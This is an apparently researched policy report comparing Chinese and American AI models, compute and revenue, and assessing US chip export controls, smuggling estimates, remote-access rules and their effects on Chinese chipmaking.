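The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's mathematical skill but less than half of its science score. Distilled models can therefore look better on some tests than they are in general use. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

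#### Accusations and replies

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of these outputs, while about four billion are enough to distil R1. That is enough to have made a difference, but it doesn't show how much of MiniMax's progress came from Claude's outputs.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. In its *Nature* paper on R1 later that year, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected included answers written by OpenAI's models. Epoch AI cites a more general objection from Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models. He argues that reasoning models also need large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error, and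 that no developer can get that just by copying answers.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That is possible, since American models often refuse to help with attacks and so provide few examples to copy. But the weakness had largely disappeared three months later.

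### Where compute still shows

In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. It cited an Arena ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), in which K3 beat the best American models.

Days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the task in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

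Two models that score about the same on a short test can differ widely on a long task, because small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 32 steps in a row 52% of the time, while one at 95% would do so only 19% of the time.

Training a model for long tasks also takes a lot of compute, because each practice attempt is long. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 but gave it substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The new model performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, in three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), even though Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write attack code. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from using more compute.

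AI developers spend most of their compute on research experiments and much less on the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu also do this, so copying has evidently not removed their need to experiment. A company with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test them at a larger scale, where some methods work much better.

Limited computing capacity also restricts how many users Chinese AI companies can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Releasing the weights gets around this limit by letting other companies run the model on their own chips, but those companies then keep most of the money.

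### Many users and little revenue

Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The breakdown, in billions of dollars a year at recent rates, comes from 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of the study on the financial news site Wallstreetcn:

| Company | Annualised AI revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic | 65 |
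| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models, so the true Chinese share is somewhat higher. According to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), Rhodium Group also found a tenfold gap, although it put DeepSeek at only $0.5 billion.

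A lack of users doesn't explain the gap. In the week of November 2 to 8, Chinese models processed 55% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many models. But most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, and tokens from cheap models bring in little money. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) reports a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Open models received only 4% of those companies' spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total was about 3.6%.

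Open weights also make it hard for a developer to charge for its models. On August 26, Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights. By September 15, 26 other companies were offering the same model, eight of them for less. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model rose by 17%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

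Low revenue makes it harder for Chinese companies to buy compute, but share sales, bank loans and state funds help to make up for it. Rhodium Group estimates that these companies will invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). That is 17% of the American figure, while the Chinese industry's revenue is about 10% of the American industry's.

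### Whether the lag follows the compute

If compute alone determined how good a model was, Chinese models would be much further behind. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A rival that always had a tenth as much would trail by about 20 months:

lag = ln(10) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.66 years

But methods also improve, and both countries learn most of them. If better methods tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, progress would be twelvefold a year and the lag would be 11 months. To trail by only eight months, the rival would have to be about twice as efficient as the leader, and to trail by two months, between six and seven times as efficient. Epoch AI's guess about distillation could cover most of that range. However, the tripling is only an illustration, and some Chinese developers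 have more than a tenth of an American rival's compute.

It is less clear how much compute explains past changes in the gap. China's known AI clusters grew relative to America's during 2024 but had fallen back by July 2025. This roughly matches the LessWrong comparison, in which the gap between the two countries' models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But R1 also appeared just as developers were learning to build reasoning models, which improved efficiency far more than most changes do, so its success may be due more to timing than to chips.

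Since then, the measures have moved in different directions. By Raschka's method, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models has risen from three months to four. On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. These figures don't establish whether the lag follows the compute gap.

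Epoch AI attributes the fairly steady lag to a fairly steady gap in compute, although it has little data on developers' total compute. It expects American data centre construction to widen both gaps over the next few years. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap in AI may already be widening. According to a summary of his views on the site 4o4-ai, Lambert assumes a large difference in compute and is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead. He thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. If so, benchmarks understate the American lead. In his Interconnects post *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

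The difference between public and private test results supports Lambert's view, and distillation probably accounts for part of the rest. Unreleased models also make the gap uncertain. If an American developer's best private model is six months ahead of its best public one, a Chinese developer that seems to be three months behind is actually nine months behind, unless it is also holding back a better model.

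## Whether chip export controls can be enforced

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought compute equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, and American rules did little to restrict this until November 2026. The original sale is easier to control than what happens afterwards, because a buyer can resell a chip or rent it out long after it leaves the American seller.

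### How a chip comes under American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a sale needs a licence by looking at the chip, the destination, the buyer and sometimes the intended use.

It measures the chip by total processing performance (TPP), counting speed in trillions of operations per second. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a data centre chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. The threshold falls to 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their die area. The H20 has a TPP of just under 2,400 and a large die, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until 2025. Those limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength.

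China belongs to "Country Group D:5", the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. Since November 2023 the licence requirement for chip exports has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. Selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan therefore requires a licence, though selling to a Japanese-owned company there may not.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS regulates them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories depend on some of these, so a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China can need American permission for each leg. TSMC has a strong incentive to comply because it needs American tools and customers, but a small trading firm that plans to close after a few sales has much less.

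BIS either judges a licence application on its merits (*case-by-case review*) or starts by assuming it will refuse (a *presumption of denial*). Switching from one to the other can open or close a market without changing the list of restricted chips.

### Four years of changes

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips as capable as the A100 that also have fast links to other chips |
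| October 2023 | BIS drops the test for fast links, which Nvidia had met by slowing them down, and adds the headquarters rule |
| December 2024 | BIS extends its reach over foreign-made products and restricts HBM |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
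| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to China |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 licences |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters rule still applies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

In September 2025 BIS also extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it then suspended that change for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

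The AI Diffusion Rule created uncertainty about export licences even though BIS never enforced it. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and would have given most of those in the middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also moved the headquarters-based licence requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce that system, exporters began to ask whether they still needed licences to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

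Licence requirements still applied after the May 2025 announcement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap, though Trump officials disputed that any gap existed. Eighteen months looks too long, because the guidance came out only 12 months after the announcement. Whatever the legal position was, the guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

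### The H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling the H200 and similar chips to China. The limits are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X only just fits, at about 20,900. A Blackwell chip, at about 2.5 H100e, is nearly twice over the limit. The seller must also certify that:

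- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to users in the United States;
- the customer will screen whoever uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

Trump added a condition of his own, that the United States receive 25% of the sales.

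BIS can check some of these terms from within the United States. The laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's accounts show how many chips it has sold domestically. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it "structurally very difficult" to verify how buyers inside China intend to use the chips. A data centre that serves an online shop during the day could train a model for a military contractor at night, and the chips would look the same from outside.

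The promise not to delay American orders is also hard to test, because chips for both markets depend on the same supply of high-bandwidth memory. IFP calculates that if this supply can't grow, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Together, those B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. A seller could deny that any particular order was late for this reason, and BIS would struggle to prove otherwise.

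The policy can also, oddly, be stricter on a Chinese company's data centres abroad than on those in China. Tencent can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shenzhen, but BIS applies a presumption of denial to the same chips for a Tencent data centre in Malaysia.

#### Approved and shipped

The best evidence on the licences comes from Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868.

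The cap on volume makes the larger number, 3.4 million chips, unrealistic. Shipping that many would require American users to have received 6.8 million of the same models, which is more than all the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Shipping only the approved chips would still require American users to have received about 1.76 million.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had been shipped to China by the summer. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He also called the quantity "trivial", although about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy the chips (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026)).

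Sales then picked up, and in November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, about 9% of the number licensed and enough to raise China's stock of compute by 4%. The US government's 25% share of the revenue would be $600 million. Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China.

American licensing and Chinese import controls both held down sales. Chinese companies need Beijing's permission to buy the chips, which it decides case by case. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. The small number of deliveries is therefore poor evidence that American officials were careful.

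#### Rushed approvals and doubtful buyers

Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). He sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies are consulted on every decision, which doesn't conflict with the report because officials can consult another agency and then overrule it.

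Four of the approved buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---:|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **272,000** |

That is 31% of all the approved chips. McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China. But his percentage matches their share of the chips approved in licences, and nobody has published a breakdown of the chips shipped. Bloomberg Law also found that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

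The more serious allegation concerns Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms named in Nvidia's applications. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, described them as fake companies and suspected "smuggling fronts". The *New York Times* found that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions, according to CNBC. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them, only what it would mean "if" it had. The committee also says that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", which would mean the ratings couldn't help officials decide which applications to investigate.

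Nvidia says its limited shipments were legal and that BIS authorised them. It describes a review that lasted more than six months, with strict conditions.

### Counting smuggled chips

Chips can be smuggled by a company outside China that buys them lawfully and passes them on, or by a buyer that conceals who will end up with them. Huawei used a variation when it obtained dies from TSMC through a proxy. The deception took place at the factory, before there was a finished chip to smuggle.

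Nobody keeps a register of smuggled chips, so any total has to come from indirect evidence such as prosecutions, press investigations and trade records. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The median is about 2.3 times the bottom of the range, and the top is about 2.4 times the median, which is the usual pattern when an estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities. The biggest uncertainty in such an estimate is the share of smuggled chips that nobody has found. For instance, 100,000 known chips would imply a total of 200,000 if investigators had found half of all smuggled chips, and a million if they had found a tenth.

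ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000 H100e, but well inside Epoch AI's range. It is just below the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, while Epoch AI's median is above that figure. Smugglers may therefore have supplied more American compute to China than legal sales did. Epoch AI's median is still only about 3% of the world's stock of 20 million H100e.

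Trade records provide a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. According to Juniewicz's figures, Malaysia's records for 2024 and 2025 omit $3.2 billion of the server trade that China recorded. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100e, including buildings, that would buy about 100,000 H100e, or 15% of Epoch AI's median. Smugglers' markups would lower this figure, but it would rise if the cost of buildings were excluded, since the $3.2 billion covers only servers.

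Some of the Malaysian gap could be innocent confusion over customs codes, like that in Taiwan's trade with the United States. The gap is suspicious mainly because it is so large and because an exporter breaking American rules has a reason to leave the sale out of the records, while the Chinese importer does not.

#### Megaspeed

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

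The reported purchases totaled $12 billion, which would buy about 375,000 H100e at $32,000 each, more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. It has not been established how many of the chips, if any, reached China. A Singapore company that kept its chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese customers would have been in a very different legal position from one that shipped them to Shenzhen.

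### Renting chips abroad

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence.

Chinese companies have rented many chips abroad. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post from a data centre services company, INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia (about 5,750 H100e, at 2.5 H100e per chip), and Tencent signed $1.2 billion of contracts for 15,000 through a Japanese provider (about 37,500 H100e). ChinaTalk put the total rented at just over a million H100e, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. If the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can use,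 renting is therefore a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling.

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. The administration then acted through regulation, and its rule took effect on November 19, three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security released it.

#### What the November rule requires

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them on from one foreign owner or country to another, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or elsewhere in group D:5. In H100s, the threshold is:

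12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

For newer equipment, the threshold is about 300 Blackwell chips, or roughly four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Both of Introl's examples would have far exceeded it. Running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, 758 H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, around 70% of what Meituan needed to train LongCat 2.0. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service or train a small model, but not enough to compete with the largest developers.

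Compute in separate buildings counts together toward the threshold if the operator links the buildings to work as one system. Operators would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres to rent out a million H100 equivalents without crossing the threshold.

The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well on one that already has all the chips it wants.

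The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any customer there. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences for these countries, so dropping it in May 2025 left them without a general licence requirement for another 18 months.

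The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on the parameters of some AI models, but keeps its worldwide controls on foreign-made chips. It also limits how a factory can show that a chip it makes for an unfamiliar designer isn't a restricted AI chip. This change responds to the kind of deception Huawei used on TSMC.

One exemption lets data centres run recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies without counting that compute. It could be hard to police because those systems run on the same chips as language models. An inspector would have to know what software a customer was running, perhaps for months at a time.

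Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have an obvious argument against penalties for what they did before November.

### Whether BIS can keep up

Critics from both parties doubt that BIS has been doing its job. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, says BIS seemed to approve advanced chips "with little scrutiny". In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce officials describe "chaos" and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

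The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. This appears to reflect a lack of confidence in the bureau. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

Defenders of the licensing system point to its refusals. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that BIS approved only about one in four of the chips requested and said it didn't seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". That is some evidence of scrutiny, but companies may ask for more than they expect to get, and the volume cap would have ruled out many of the requests anyway. A better defence is that most of the known leakage happened outside the licensing system. Until November, some chips could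 be sold to Malaysia without a licence, so BIS would have missed them even if it had rejected every bad application.

Within days of the November rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

The new rule gives BIS much more to do. BIS expected the H200 policy to bring in only about 100 extra applications a year, but it now has to license chip sales to five more countries and find out whom data centres around the world are serving. Much of that work falls on chip sellers and data centre operators, who must investigate their customers' ownership. They have the best information, but they also earn money from the sale. The rule applies only when they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use. American regulations define knowledge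 to include awareness of a high probability of that use, so deliberately looking away is no defence, but it is still hard to prove what a salesperson suspected.

Governments in the region could help or obstruct enforcement. The US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia and Singapore have large data centre industries to protect, so they have reason both to cooperate with the United States and to avoid inspecting their own customers too closely.

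### How to tell if leakage is falling

Arrests and seizures are a poor measure of chip smuggling because they also rise when policing increases. Inspecting randomly chosen chips would be much better. If inspectors looked for 1,000 licensed chips and found 930 where they were supposed to be, they could estimate that 7% of all licensed chips were missing, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. Repeating the inspections a year later would show whether that share had changed. Inspectors would need access to the chips, which is easier to get in Malaysia or Singapore than in China.

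The Malaysian trade gap should shrink if the new licences work. But it could also shrink because smugglers changed routes, so analysts would have to check whether a similar gap had opened in the figures for Thailand, Indonesia and countries not on the list.

Prices would also help show how well the controls are enforced. When smuggling gets harder, a smuggled chip should cost more relative to the same chip in the United States. This ratio is more useful than the smuggled chip's price alone because a worldwide shortage raises both prices.

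Rented chips may be the easiest to track. After February 17, 2027, BIS will know how much compute operators have asked to provide to Chinese customers. If applications cover only 100,000 H100e, against ChinaTalk's estimate of a million, either the rentals have mostly ended or operators are hiding them. Empty data centres in South-East Asia, or new customers from other countries, would suggest that the rentals have mostly ended, while full data centres whose operators can't name their customers would suggest that operators are hiding them.

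## Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI or sped up Chinese chipmaking

Even perfectly enforced export controls could fail if they pushed China into making good chips sooner. By December 2026, there was fairly good evidence that American controls were slowing the training of Chinese models and had helped Chinese chipmakers win customers from Nvidia. There was much less evidence that China was making more or better chips than it would have made without the controls.

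Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, and Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls began in October 2022. As Blablová and Rahman note, a 2017 government plan listed hardware as one of China's weak points in AI, and large state investments in chipmaking followed. A factory that opens in 2026 could have been built because of the controls, that older policy or the demand for AI chips. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.7 million Chinese patents to the scientific papers they probably drew on, and finds that Chinese inventors depend less on American science than they used to. If this move toward self-reliance would have continued anyway, comparing China before and after the controls would overstate their effect.

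The timing is also misleading because stockpiles delay the controls' effects. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock of Korean memory to run out only in 2026, so the December 2024 memory controls may do most of their damage to Huawei's output in 2027.

### Delayed models and rationed chatbots

Chinese developers were complaining about compute well before the latest rules. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American AI labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. Meeting daily demand from users took up most of Chinese developers' compute and left little for research, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The gap Lin described is wider than the sevenfold gap between the two countries, probably because he was comparing individual companies.

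The complaints became more specific in November 2026, when BIS restricted the renting of American chips abroad:

- **Tencent.** Its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would take longer to train, as Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported. Tencent had been releasing a new version of its Hunyuan model about every two months.
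- **Moonshot.** The company expects the time between major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
- **Z.ai.** It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. The new rule could push the launch into 2027.
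- **Alibaba.** Its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter, but it set a target of only 30 to 45% for next year, partly because of the rule (饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). It may also lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026).
- **DeepSeek.** Users who don't pay reported daily caps and found that long conversations were cutting off (Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

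Most of these are forecasts companies made within days of the rule taking effect, and an executive who expects a difficult year has a reason to blame Washington. Z.ai did miss a date, but one of the people who described the delay to reporters attributed it partly to American developers' defences against distillation, which are not export controls. DeepSeek's caps show that it was short of compute, but that can happen to any popular service.

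The companies' changes of plan are better evidence than their complaints. Tencent is withdrawing from some compute contracts it had already prepaid, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), an account of its earnings call. Alibaba lowered its investors' expectations, and its new target implies 5 to 15% less revenue next year than if its cloud business had kept growing at 53%. Some of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway, since few businesses grow that fast for long. Tencent's next Hunyuan model will be a useful test, because the old schedule would have had it arriving around the end of 2026.

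### Controls on chips and on the machines that make them

Restricting sales of finished chips probably helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by sending them Nvidia's customers, but restricting chipmaking equipment makes it harder for them to supply those customers. The United States has done both, so Huawei's progress since 2022 reflects the combined effect.

A third restriction, on the use of foreign factories, did the clearest damage to a Chinese chip design. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren introduced the BR100, which on paper could perform 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, but American rules cut off that supply, and the BR100 never went into large-scale production.

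Blablová and Rahman's figures also allow a rough comparison of chip speeds before and after the controls. The best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018. In 2022, leaving aside the BR100, the H100 was 2.6 times as fast as Huawei's 910B. In 2025, Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. China therefore did nearly all of its catching up on speed before the controls had time to take effect. The controls may have stopped China from catching up further, or the remaining improvements may have been harder.

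Older equipment also slows production. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). If engineers had to wait for finished chips before adjusting the process, they could make three rounds of improvements in two years at SMIC and eight at TSMC.

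Equipment controls work only if other countries join in. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chinese companies on American restriction lists bought more lithography machines from ASML. The Dutch government restricted those sales only several years later, under American pressure.

The controls have also given China a reason to develop its own chipmaking machines. Investors have put a lot of money into Huawei's toolmaker SiCarrier, though that doesn't show how well its machines work. SMIC aims to raise its most advanced capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei was building three factories in August 2025. Forecasts for those factories assumed that China could get enough lithography machines and American equipment, according to *Huawei Executive*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology. As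 long as the factories need foreign equipment, controls on that equipment hold back the expansion that chip controls encourage.

### Nvidia's fall and Huawei's orders

Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls. Bernstein estimated its share at 66% in 2024. Huang put it at 50% in May 2025 and said in spring 2026 that "we have now dropped to zero". He argued that American policy had "already largely backfired". These figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the decline is too large to be explained by differences in measurement.

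The zero refers only to legal sales of new AI chips, and it didn't last, because Nvidia briefly sold the H200 in China later in the year. Chinese companies also kept using Nvidia chips that were older, rented or smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

Beijing is responsible for much of the final drop. In spring 2026, American rules required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, so no shipment could satisfy both. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Those chips would add roughly 30% to the compute in China. The 600,000 figure is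 hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the $2.4 billion of such chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 25. But even if the true number is a fraction of that, withholding approval would show that the Chinese government is willing to slow its own AI companies to protect its chipmakers.

Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But the research firm TrendForce projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, so Huawei could reach its target without gaining market share. Prices have also risen, and if Huawei charged 20% more for every chip, it could reach its target by selling only a third more chips.

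Changes in developers' behavior are stronger evidence that the controls backfired. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024, 15 months after the controls began. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Ascend chips, but did not offer the same access to Nvidia or AMD. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CANN software now has more than four million developers, though Nvidia's CUDA still has far more. Developers could keep using Chinese chips and software even after the controls end.

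Alibaba now expects most of its additional AI compute after 2027 to come from its own chip unit, T-Head. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Wu's assessment is more credible than a Huawei executive's statement in August 2025 that Chinese firms could largely overcome American restrictions, because Alibaba is planning its own spending around it. But Wu, like the Huawei executive, has chips to promote, and he spoke on the same call in which he lowered a growth target.

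### What the statistical studies can identify

The most careful estimates concern American companies. Crosignani and colleagues studied how American suppliers fared when BIS added one of their Chinese customers to its restriction lists. They compared each supplier, from three years before the listing to three years after, with similar-sized firms in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, filters out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general tariff.

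The affected suppliers also ended 50 to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than the comparison firms did. They formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that a buyer would pass the goods on. Over three years they did not make up for the loss with customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell. Their shares dropped 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156.

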